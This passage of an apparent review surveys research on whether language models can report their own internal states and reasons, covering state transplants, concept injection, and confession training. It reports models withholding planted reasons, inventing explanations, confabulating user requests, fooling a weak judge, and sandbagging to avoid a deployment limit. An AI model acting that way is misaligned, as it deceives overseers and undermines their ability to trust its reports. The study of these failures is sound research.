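To find what carried the report, the researchers compared the cached values from runs whose document stated the answer with those from runs whose document was irrelevant. Averaging the difference at each layer gives a direction:

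$$d = \text{mean}(V_{\text{supporting}} - V_{\text{irrelevant}})$$

They calculated it from some kinds of fact, such as capitals, and tested it on others, such as painters. After the model had answered, they added a multiple of the direction to the stored values or subtracted it:

$$V' = V \pm \alpha d$$

They ran this test on the two smaller models. With $\alpha = 3$, it reversed at least 98.9% of reports for every kind of document, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. But $\alpha = 1$, which matches the average natural difference, had a much smaller effect. After an irrelevant document, it changed 43% of OLMo's reports and 5% of Qwen's. Because $\alpha = 3$ is three times the average natural difference, its results show that this direction can control the report, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it.

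The researchers avoided this problem in a further experiment by using only values that had occurred in real runs. They copied all the question-and-answer states from one run to another but kept the recipient's own component along the fitted directions, this time for keys as well as values. Only 1.1% of OLMo's reports and none of Qwen's changed, compared with 100% after a full transplant. When they copied only the component along those directions, 97.9% of OLMo's reports and 100% of Qwen's changed.

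The component made up 12% to 16% of the difference between the two runs' values and 25% to 36% of the difference between their keys, measured by squared size. Restoring other components of matching size had almost no effect on the transplant. The report therefore depended on a small and fairly specific part of what the model had stored.

### Having a reason available and acting on it

A model already knows that the capital of France is Paris before it reads this in a document. If it then answers "Paris", it may have used the document, its memory or both, and the experiment provides no independent way to check. The trace might record that the document contained the answer, or that the model took the answer from it. Similarly, an agent that remembers reading the readme file's advice to delete old copies might have deleted notes_old.txt anyway.

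Some of the results fit the idea that the trace records what was available. In three of the four models, copying only the stored states for the question changed 75% to 100% of reports, while copying only those for the answer changed at most 3%. A model can detect that a document is relevant as soon as it reads the question, before it answers. But the researchers counted the tokens just before the answer as part of the question, and the model chooses the first word of its answer at those tokens.

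Another result connects the trace to the model's choice of source. The researchers applied the fitted value directions while the model was reading the question and answering it. When the instructions favoured the document, a push towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's to the remembered fact. When the instructions warned that the document might be wrong, a push towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's. Random directions switched far fewer, although they switched 24% of OLMo's answers towards the document. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the trace may reflect a source's availability, its actual use or some combination.

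The 0% and 100% figures come only from runs in which the model had given the expected answer and the expected report. These made up at least 92% of runs in most conditions, and about 81% of those in which the smallest OLMo model read an irrelevant fact. The figures therefore show what a normal report depends on, not how often models report their sources correctly. The study also used only one wording of the question about the source.

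### Detecting an earlier injection

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model could report a past state that no text had produced. While Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the opening exchange of a conversation, they added a pattern for a concept such as "love" or "programming" to its middle layers. They then stopped the injection and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. The researchers had written that message in advance, so the injection could not have affected its wording, and the model could detect it only from the cached states.

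When the researchers only described the experiment and asked about an injection, the model almost always denied it. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added an explanation of how cached states can carry information forward and the abstract of Lindsey's paper on introspection. With this background, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Filler text of the same length helped much less.

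The researchers also tested whether the model could pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. They measured how much its choice revealed about the correct concept, a quantity called mutual information:

$$I = H(\text{choice}) - H(\text{choice} \mid \text{concept})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. A model that always identified the right item on the list would score $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. The model's score rose from 0.61 bits without the background text to 1.05 bits with it, about as much information as ruling out half the list. The best of 24 combinations of question and background text scored 1.66 bits.

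These averages combine very different results for different concepts. With the accurate background, the model chose "programming" after 99.7% of injections of that concept, but it also often chose it after injections of other concepts. It identified "cats" and "bread" less than 1% of the time. The same researchers, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, note in a blog post that the model could not reliably name the concept without a list to choose from.

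Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for where the signal arose using the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to its earlier layers. In some conditions, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% a few layers below the top, then fell sharply in the last two or three. They also read the choice of concept from one of these late layers. A model can therefore deny something in its reply even though some of its internal states carry evidence for it.

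The effect of the prompt is hard to explain. The model reached its highest accuracy, 84%, when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and put meaningless Latin filler before the question. It did equally well when they gave it the accurate background but told it, falsely, that they had retrained its weights. In Llama-3.3-70B, however, the background text led the model to report an injection in 97% of trials that had none. The vague question is also easier to answer without any knowledge of the past, because an injected concept can still be active, and so seem salient, even if the model has not noticed the injection.

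### Defending a false memory of the request

A report can depend on stored states and still be wrong, as when Lindsey's model accepted the inserted word "bread". *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) reports inducing a similar error in models about what the user had asked for.

Ou recorded a model's internal states as it prepared to write a haiku about a quark. After removing a component shared with other prompts, Ou added the rest to the last few positions of a prompt for a haiku about a cellphone. The edit was active only while the model read the prompt. Ou tested eight pairs of topics on six reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. When Ou asked the models to quote the request, they named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic pair. In the four models whose poems Ou could score reliably, 95 of 96 poems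 were about the injected topic.

Telling the models the truth made little difference. Even when the prompt repeated the topic the user had requested, only 3% of poems were about that topic alone. In one of the models, R1-Qwen-7B, the written reasoning after this warning included an invented story about the user 46% of the time. In one example, the prompt asked for a haiku about a quark, but the model reasoned that the user had "corrected themselves" and asked for antibiotics, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, the model treated the injected topic as the request without inventing a story.

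Unlike the models in Lindsey's experiments, these models did not report an injection. Ou suggests that a model can notice a foreign concept when it has an intact record of the conversation to compare it with, but that this edit changed the model's representation of the request itself. That explanation may be incomplete. In one variation, Ou edited only the states over a neutral instruction at the end. The model still misquoted the topic in seven of eight cases, even though the states over the request and the warning were intact.

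The injection may simply have been strong enough to push the word "quark" into anything the model wrote. Ou tried to produce the same effect with ordinary steering and found that pushes strong enough to change the topic usually made the model repeat itself. This makes that explanation less likely, but it doesn't show that the model had formed a belief about the user. Either way, a model can give a coherent history of a request that never occurred, so the owner of the deleted file should check an explanation such as "you told me to remove old copies" against the actual message.

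### What injection experiments detect

Singh and colleagues argue that models may be reporting that something is unusual without detecting that anyone has altered their internal states. They added trials with no injection and a strange prompt, in which they told the model that it was obsessed with a topic such as sushi and had to bring it up in every reply.

When the only choices were an injection or no injection, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 48.5% of trials with strange prompts, but in only 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in none of the ordinary trials. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also mistook strange prompts for injections. Adding a third option, for a manipulated prompt, did not solve the problem. With one version of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B labelled 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as manipulated prompts.

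The mistake in the two-option test is partly understandable. A prompt that tells a model to think constantly about sushi does, in a sense, put a thought into it, and the only other answer was that nothing had happened. The three-option test is more damaging because a correct answer was available. Singh and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where an unusual one came from. Their results mainly limit what can be inferred from a model's "yes". *Latent Introspection* supports the same limit, since its model did at least as well when told a false story about retrained weights as when given the correct account of the intervention.

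Some of the negative results may also depend on the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B never detected a real injection when Singh and colleagues gave it two options. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the same model was only 55% accurate without a background text, but 79% to 94% accurate with one, even when the text was about something else.

The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald raise a different criticism in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and found that the models could often detect an injection without identifying the concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 4% to 54% of injections but correctly identified only 1% to 14%. It never reported an injection in the 30 trials without one. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, its mistakes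 would probably resemble the correct answer more often.

Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, which makes the test more like a question about the past. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before. But when the injection had been in the middle or later layers, Qwen mentioned the correct concept much less often than when the injection continued. Many correct identifications in the usual test may therefore occur because the injection is still pushing the model towards the word as it answers.

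The injections also made Qwen agree with some strange claims. At one setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often to the real question about its own injection at that setting, so a general tendency to agree doesn't fully explain those answers, though it does make a single "yes" less convincing.

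Lederman and Mahowald accept that the list test in *Latent Introspection* shows that an injected concept has lasting effects. But they object that those effects could make the model more likely to pick the right item from a list without it recognising that anything had happened to it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit on their conclusion.

### A mechanism for saying yes

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the computation that produces these detections in Gemma-3-27B. They found features they call gates, which normally push the model towards answering "no". An injected concept activates many earlier features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "yes". Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on many of the same gates.

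When the researchers returned the gates' activity to normal but left the injection in place, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also measured how often the model named the right concept after they began its answer with a statement that it had detected one. That rate fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming the concept depends largely on other parts of the model.

In 23% of the pairs that the researchers made from easily detected concepts, the model detected both an injection and its exact opposite. That should not happen if the model detects injections only because some concepts happen to push it towards "yes". Training also matters. Before it was trained to be an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose intermediate versions are public, false alarms nearly disappeared after training on pairs of better and worse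 answers.

The mechanism is compatible with the other criticisms and in some ways supports them. A circuit that responds to many kinds of disturbance could well also respond to strange prompts, as Singh and colleagues suspect. The separation between detecting a concept and naming it agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

The circuit also does not fully explain how models access their earlier states. Macar and colleagues followed Lindsey's procedure, in which the injection is still active when the model answers, and found that disabling whole attention layers hardly affected detection. But if the injection has stopped, as in *Latent Introspection*, information from the earlier exchange can reach the answer only through attention. The gates may still affect whether the model says "yes", but something else must first retrieve the earlier state.

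### Which criticisms reach the transplants

A tendency to answer "yes" can't explain the transplant results, because the models had to choose between "context" and "knowledge", and the researchers could change their answers in either direction. General sensitivity to anomalies doesn't fit well either. Every transplant between different kinds of document creates a mismatch between the document and the later states, and detecting only this mismatch wouldn't lead a model to answer "context" in one case and "knowledge" in the other.

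The model's report depended on what the copied states contained, so the objection that models detect a disturbance without its content doesn't directly apply. But the content was a single distinction between two sources, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that a model could retrieve a more detailed explanation, such as which sentence in a readme led it to delete a file.

Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between a lasting effect and a recognised one also applies to the transplants. The copied states might make the word "context" more likely without the model representing anything about how it had answered. Singh and colleagues compare such cases to judging whether a text is positive or negative. A model also uses its internal states for that, but nobody calls it introspection. Afendulev and colleagues claim only that the report depends causally on the earlier states.

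The transplants also leave open whether the model's access is privileged. In the unedited runs, someone who could read the document, the question and the answer could easily have given the same reports. Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which also looked at conflicts between a document and a model's knowledge. Models in that study used examples to predict a score for how strongly their internal states favoured each answer. A simple classifier that received only pairs of names, such as France and Rome, did as well or better. On one score in Gemma-3-27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the model. The names stay the same when a transplant changes a report, so they can't explain the change, but they could explain how an outsider predicts an ordinary report as well as the model does.

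### When the document is gone

None of these experiments tested an ordinary chat service, so any claim about one is an inference. When Afendulev and colleagues removed a document, they left the later states unchanged. A chat service would normally recompute those states, so the trace of the document should disappear too.

Suppose the agent did delete notes_old.txt because of the readme file, and the software later cleared the readme's contents to save space. If the user then asks where the idea came from, the agent will probably say that it was its own judgment, just as the models reported "knowledge" when no document supported their answer. It is harder to predict how a model would explain an answer such as "Tokyo", because it might recognise the mistake and guess that a document had misled it.

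Researchers could test this by removing the document and either keeping the later states or recomputing them. If the inference is right, the model should still give its report only when they keep the states. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with updated facts makes this plausible, since recomputing the later states without an old record sharply reduced the models' accuracy about the past.

If the document is still in the conversation, recomputation restores the trace along with the other states. Recomputation would not restore an injected concept, because nothing in the text would produce it.

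Some services replace a file's removed contents with a placeholder. The agent could then see that it had opened the readme before the deletion, and might guess that it had followed its advice. The guess could be correct, but the agent would make the same guess even if the readme had said nothing about old copies.

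## Explanations that leave out the reason that moved the model

The models in the transplant experiments only had to choose between two labels, and neither label was awkward to give. Explaining an action requires more, because the model has to find what led to the action, use it in the answer and state it even if it sounds foolish or alarming.

Suppose the agent deleted notes_old.txt because the file was at the bottom of the list, but tells the user that it looked like an outdated copy. The real reason could be left out in three ways, which the user can't tell apart from the reply alone. The reason may be missing from everything the model can read when it answers, perhaps because the effect of the file's position arose in the top layers, or because the software removed the written reasoning that mentioned it. It may be unused, if the cached states carry it but the model answers from the file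 names anyway. Or it may be withheld, if the model retrieves it while preparing the answer but leaves it out of the reply.

Withheld reasons and missing reasons need different remedies. Rewarding a model for candour might get it to state a reason it withheld, but can't restore one that is missing. A better record of its earlier reasoning helps only if the model uses it.

To show that a model has a reason that is missing from its explanation, researchers have to extract the reason some other way. Wu and Shomali did this with a trained add-on that recovered facts from states that the models had ignored. To tell whether a model withheld a reason or didn't use it, researchers need to know whether the reason is active while the model composes its answer, either in its hidden reasoning or in its internal states.

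### A reason planted in the written reasoning

Researchers can judge an explanation more easily if they supplied the reason themselves. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won’t Say So*, asked three open reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein appears on nearly every such list. The researchers then edited the model's written reasoning to include a reason for leaving him out, and let the model continue. They tried an extreme reason, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans, and a plausible one, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name.

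The researchers sampled each of 50 such questions 100 times per model, without an inserted reason and with each type, which gave 45,000 lists. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein, or whichever item it was supposed to avoid. A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. Another language model scored the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

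| Model | Item on the list, nothing inserted | Item on the list, extreme reason | Item on the list, plausible reason | Disclosed extreme reason | Disclosed plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasons clearly changed the lists, but the models seldom mentioned the extreme reasons afterwards. They usually gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. Hao and colleagues also tried a milder wording of the hatred and a version in which the motive was to deceive humans. The models still disclosed the inserted reason between 2.8% and 19.6% of the time, so neither the shouting nor the hate speech in the original wording explains the omissions.

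DeepSeek-R1's rates may be somewhat too low. The researchers say they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing from the list, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, the total number of lists with an inserted reason. If they asked it for every list, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain an omission it hadn't made.

### Whether the models could still read the reason

The result means something different if the inserted text was no longer in the models' input when they were questioned. A chat template, the standard format that turns a conversation into input for a model, often drops the reasoning from earlier turns. If that happened here, the models couldn't see the reason and were guessing from the visible list, as o3 may have done when Transluce questioned it. Hao and colleagues write only that they appended the follow-up question to each sample, so it is unclear whether the inserted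 text was still there in the main experiment.

The disclosures suggest that the models could still read their earlier reasoning. Qwen3-235B disclosed the extreme reason in 48 of 100 samples for one question, and the highest figures for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B were 29 and 24. A model that could see only a list of scientists would be unlikely to guess that it had left one out because it hated humans. One reply mentioned an "emotionally charged instruction" in the model's private reasoning. Unless the researchers formatted some conversations differently from others, the models could probably also read the reason when they didn't disclose it.

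The study's controls are less useful on this point. When the inserted reason was an obvious fact, such as that Isaac Newton lived long before the 20th century, the models disclosed it more than 95% of the time. This shows that the scoring method can detect a disclosure, but not that the models had read the inserted text, because anyone can work out why Newton isn't on the list. The same problem affects a test in which the researchers inserted nothing and asked why Einstein was on the list. At least 96% of the explanations matched a reason in the original reasoning, but reasons for including Einstein are easy to guess.

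The best evidence comes from two conversations with DeepSeek-R1 that Hao and colleagues print in full, including the reasoning. In one, after the follow-up question, the model recalls in its reasoning that it left Einstein out from "personal resentment toward humanity" and decides it can't reveal this. Its reply withholds that reason and talks instead about scientists whose impact came later in the century. In the other, the model's new reasoning describes the omission as "intentionally provocative" and never mentions hatred. The model could have inferred that the omission was deliberate from its earlier reply, which had named Einstein among the notable omissions. It may not have used the inserted reason, or it may have avoided it without writing that down.

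These two conversations may not be typical of the 30,000 follow-ups. The researchers had told the model that its reasoning was private and the user couldn't see it without permission, which could easily encourage secrecy. The inserted text was also cruder than in the main experiment and described the omission as the model's "own decision".

In a related case, DeepSeek-R1 was given a similar instruction to avoid Abraham Lincoln, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Its reply cited the user's request as the reason for leaving Lincoln out when the instruction was in the user's message, but gave invented historical criteria when it was in the system prompt. A chat template doesn't normally remove the system prompt, so missing text is unlikely to explain the invented criteria. This is only one example, but it supports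 the view that models can leave out a reason they can still read.

Hao and colleagues also measured how far Qwen3-8B's internal states pointed in a direction associated with sycophancy, the tendency to say what pleases the user. At the last token of the follow-up question, before the reply began, the average was +0.250 when the model went on to leave out the extreme reason and −0.291 when it went on to disclose it. But Qwen3-8B disclosed extreme reasons only about 50 times in 5,000 follow-ups, and 24 of those disclosures answered the same question, so the comparison probably rests on few cases. A tendency to please also doesn't show that the model had retrieved the reason, since it might produce an agreeable explanation without retrieving it.

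The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that the reason was missing, but it can't show how many of the omitted reasons were unused and how many were withheld. Counting how often the follow-up reasoning mentioned the inserted reason would largely answer that.

### Carrying the one

A model has no evident reason to hide how it does arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and has features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives a sum that ends in 5. Together, the two paths produce 95.

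The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found a different one. They traced the answer again in the prompt from this conversation and saw the same features active.

The researchers think Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights to produce correct sums without specifying a method, whereas its explanations imitate those in its training text. This makes it unlikely that Claude deliberately withheld its method. But the experiment doesn't show whether Claude lacked information about its method when it gave the explanation or had the information and didn't use it, because the researchers traced only how it produced the sum. The features for "near 92" may have left information in the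 cached states that Claude could have used in its explanation. Tracing the explanation could show whether it did.

Lindsey and colleagues' account of the addition is itself incomplete. Their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does. The question "how did you get that?" is also a little ambiguous, since someone who asks it about a sum often wants a way to check the answer. The school method serves that purpose well, but giving it as the explanation would mislead a user who took it as evidence of how Claude will behave on other sums.

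### Moves without written reasons

In an experiment described online in 2026, researchers taught two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, tasks whose rules the researchers already knew, so they didn't need to trace the models' computation. They trained the models to answer without written reasoning, then asked them to explain their answers.

In one task, the model had to look up two Greek letters in a table of numbers, subtract the smaller number from the larger and find the result in a table of colours. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and the tables changed every time, so the model couldn't memorise the colours. Another task was an invented game on a four-by-four board, in which a piece could capture only from certain "hot" squares. The researchers also used chess puzzles and, as an easy baseline, sorting numbers into increasing order.

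Both models got better at all four tasks during training, but their explanations of the chess moves and the invented game didn't improve at the same rate. The models often made up rules, for example that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot. They could usually explain the sorting, but sometimes described it as alphabetical.

Even a correct explanation of a simple task proved little. In an earlier version of the table task, the model had to add the two numbers. It often stated this rule correctly after training, but it had guessed the rule about as often before training. A test of this kind therefore needs a rule that the model wouldn't guess and a measurement from before training.

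The researchers also let the models write out their reasoning while learning the invented game. Both learned to play it, but neither learned to state its rules correctly. Llama started to give wrong rules, while gpt-oss-20b kept answering that it didn't know the game. That answer was more candid than a made-up rule, but the model was using the rules well enough to choose its moves.

The models had no obvious motive to withhold the rules, so they probably either couldn't access them or could but failed to use them in their explanations. The design doesn't separate these two possibilities. Another problem is that training on such a narrow task can damage a model's ability to talk about that task at all. After long training on chess, the models had trouble giving any coherent explanation of a move, and sometimes answered a chess question with another move. Larger models that learned the same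 tasks in more varied ways might do better.

Researchers could test whether the rules were unused by training a model to explain some tasks correctly and then asking it about others. If it could then describe a rule that it hadn't been trained to describe and couldn't guess before the training, the information must have been available all along.

### Rewarding an honest confession

Most attempts to improve models' reports have focused on honesty about bad behavior. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can produce a report after its answer when prompted by a system message. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. Another model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. The score doesn't affect the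 reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

The scoring model doesn't need to be told whether the answer broke a rule. OpenAI's researchers expect honest confessions anyway, because pointing to a real fault is usually easier than inventing a false account that survives scrutiny. They tested this by training GPT-5 Thinking with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures.

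Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model broke an instruction:

$$P(\text{broke, not confessed}) = P(\text{broke}) \times P(\text{not confessed} \mid \text{broke})$$

If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, missed confessions in 4.4% of all cases would mean that it failed to confess 22% of the time it broke them. According to OpenAI, most missed confessions came from confusion, such as not noticing a mistake, rather than an attempt to mislead.

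Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model making a confession has the same weights as the model that wrote the answer, and can use attention to reach both the written reasoning and the unwritten activations. The layer limit keeps it from reaching quite all of those activations. But many confessions need only the text. In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but the first sentence, marked "(12)", has 11 words. The confession admitted that the counts were wrong, which anyone could have found by counting the words.

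The confession was less informative about why the labels were there. Barak and colleagues describe them as a trick the model learned in training to get past the weak judge. In their paraphrase, the confession presents the labels as part of an honest attempt that failed. The attempt may have appeared that way in the model's written reasoning too, where the model noted that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. Still, a report can correctly identify which instruction an answer broke and leave out what made the model answer that way.

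The same gap appeared in a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it seemed to do worse on this test. Barak and colleagues read the borderline cases and found that the model usually admitted giving wrong answers, which were visible anyway, but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. It could at least have guessed this motive, because its context included the rule about deployment. The test can't show whether the model failed to infer the motive or withheld it.

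Confessions also did relatively poorly on tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. A second model that looked for such influences often did worse when reading the confession than when reading the written reasoning. Barak and colleagues note that these tests don't fit a method designed to report wrongdoing. But these tests come closer than most of the others to examining why a model gave its answer.

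### More candour or better access

Training did improve the confessions. When the model had behaved badly, it became more likely to state that the behavior had broken an instruction, and less likely to say it wasn't sure whether the behavior had happened. Greater honesty is one possible cause. But in an online discussion, one of the OpenAI researchers reported that the model hadn't deliberately left anything out in the missed confessions they examined from before training either. Others suggested that the model had mainly become more thorough, and the researcher thought this might be right but didn't rule out some gain in honesty. Reading the same text more thoroughly would also produce better confessions.

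Other experiments show more clearly that training can make models more candid. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. When questioned after sabotage tasks, these models were more likely to reveal the hidden objectives they had pursued, even under pressure to conceal them. The training examples did not mention those objectives, so the models must have got the information elsewhere. The training probably made them more willing to disclose it.

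A team at Anthropic tested this more directly with models separately trained to lie about particular facts. Training on honest reports about unrelated matters raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test, three of which used models trained to lie. Those models knew the facts and were concealing them, so an improvement there is good evidence of greater candour, but it is no reason to expect the same training to help Claude describe how it adds numbers.

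A different approach adds a small set of trained weights, called an adapter, that makes a model describe its own hidden behavior. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested such an adapter on seven behaviors that researchers had trained into models, such as giving harmful advice only on a particular topic. It detected all seven, while an earlier method, Introspection Adapters, missed some and consistently reported wrong behaviors in their place. The new adapter made about half as many false reports as the earlier method.

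Kutsyk and Zieliński's adapter also detected broad misbehavior that would not have been predictable from the model's training data alone, which suggests that the adapter used information in the model's weights and not just the data. However, an adapter changes the model, so this result doesn't show that the original model could have used the same information in an ordinary reply. The adapter's reports also describe dispositions, which don't by themselves explain a particular act.

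In January 2026, Barak and colleagues proposed a simple test, which they hadn't yet run, of whether a model has privileged access when it confesses. They would ask a model to confess on behalf of another model as well as itself, and compare the accuracy of the two sets of confessions. If the model did equally well on both, its own earlier activations would probably be adding little to what it could learn from a careful reading of the transcript. If it did better when confessing for itself, the researchers would still have to rule out simpler advantages, such as familiarity with its own style or with the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

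## Whether a model explains itself better than an outside observer can

Barak and colleagues proposed comparing how well a model and an outsider with the same evidence predict or explain the model's behavior. Researchers have run several versions of this comparison since 2024. Testing for introspection as Song and colleagues define it also requires this kind of comparison. The results so far conflict, partly because researchers have counted quite different things as self-knowledge.

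### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models to predict their own replies to prompts. They asked, for example, what the second letter of a reply would be, or whether the model would choose the option that makes more money. They then ran the prompts separately to check the predictions. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

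Before training, models predicted their own behavior about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. On new sets of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, greater general ability can't explain the gap. More training examples didn't close the gap either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off after about 10,000.

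The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that didn't describe the change. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behavior then matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. When asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might work out partway through its layers that it would write "Fuji", then use the remaining layers to pick out the "u". This would explain why the models couldn't predict the main character's name in a story they would write, since one pass through the layers is too short to simulate a story. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would switch answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the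 time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

Simulation gives a model an advantage, because only its own weights produce exactly its own answers. But it doesn't require memory. The prompts in this experiment were hypothetical, so the model had no earlier reply to remember. A model that simulates something it did earlier is reconstructing it by working out what it would do, though perhaps with unusual accuracy.

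### When the outsider is a close relative

Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and learned from different data. GPT-4o may have predicted Llama badly just because the two are so unlike each other. Three of the four researchers behind the temperature experiment had raised this objection a few months earlier. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. The probabilities that a model gives to the two sentences show which it favours:

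$$D = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. Call this second measure $M$. They correlated the answers of every model A with the probabilities of every model B, including A itself, and tested whether being the same model added anything beyond being similar:

$$r(M_A, D_B) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{similarity}(A,B) + \gamma \cdot [A = B]$$

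The last term is 1 when A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. If models could access their own probabilities when answering, $\gamma$ should be clearly positive.

The 21 models included versions of OLMo that differed only in the random seed used for training. A model's answers matched the probabilities of such similar models about as well as its own, and Song and colleagues found no sign of a positive $\gamma$. An experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result. These results show that beating an unrelated model is weak evidence of privileged access. They don't refute Binder and colleagues' finding, because Binder's models needed training in self-prediction and these models had none.

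The same problem appears in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), whose results mostly favour privileged access. The researchers fed features and whole internal states from Llama-3.1-8B into the input of various models, and trained each model to describe the kind of text that produces a given state, such as the names of cities. In the table, the rating shows how closely a description of a feature matched a reference description. The score for whole states shows how well the description predicted where in a text the state would be strong. Both are out of 100.

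| Model that explains Llama-3.1-8B | Rating for features | Score for whole states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with states translated first | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained its own internal states much better than Qwen or a model almost nine times its size did, but its predecessor explained them equally well. Much of the larger model's deficit also disappeared when the researchers fitted a layer that translated Llama-3.1-8B's states into the larger model's format. So a good part of the advantage came from the states already being in a format that the explainer could use.

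How much this objection matters depends on the claim. If privilege means getting the same information with less effort, a model that can easily read its own states has it, and asking the model could be an easy way to find out what those states represent. But this advantage doesn't show that the model monitors itself, and a sibling model that took no part in the original computation has it too.

### Training a model to explain its answers

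Format matters less in another test by Li and colleagues, because the explainer saw only text. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to say whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Qwen was exactly right about itself 8.9% of the time without training and 83.4% after training, while a trained Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. A trained model could do well by answering the question as if the hint weren't there, which would again be simulation.

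A follow-up study suggests that such training teaches a model more than a set of facts. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of how it had behaved before the training began. They added a penalty to keep its behavior close to the original, but it still drifted. When the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgements about personal disputes on Reddit and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. The training explanations described only the old behavior, so if the model had merely learned them, its explanations would have fitted the old behavior instead.

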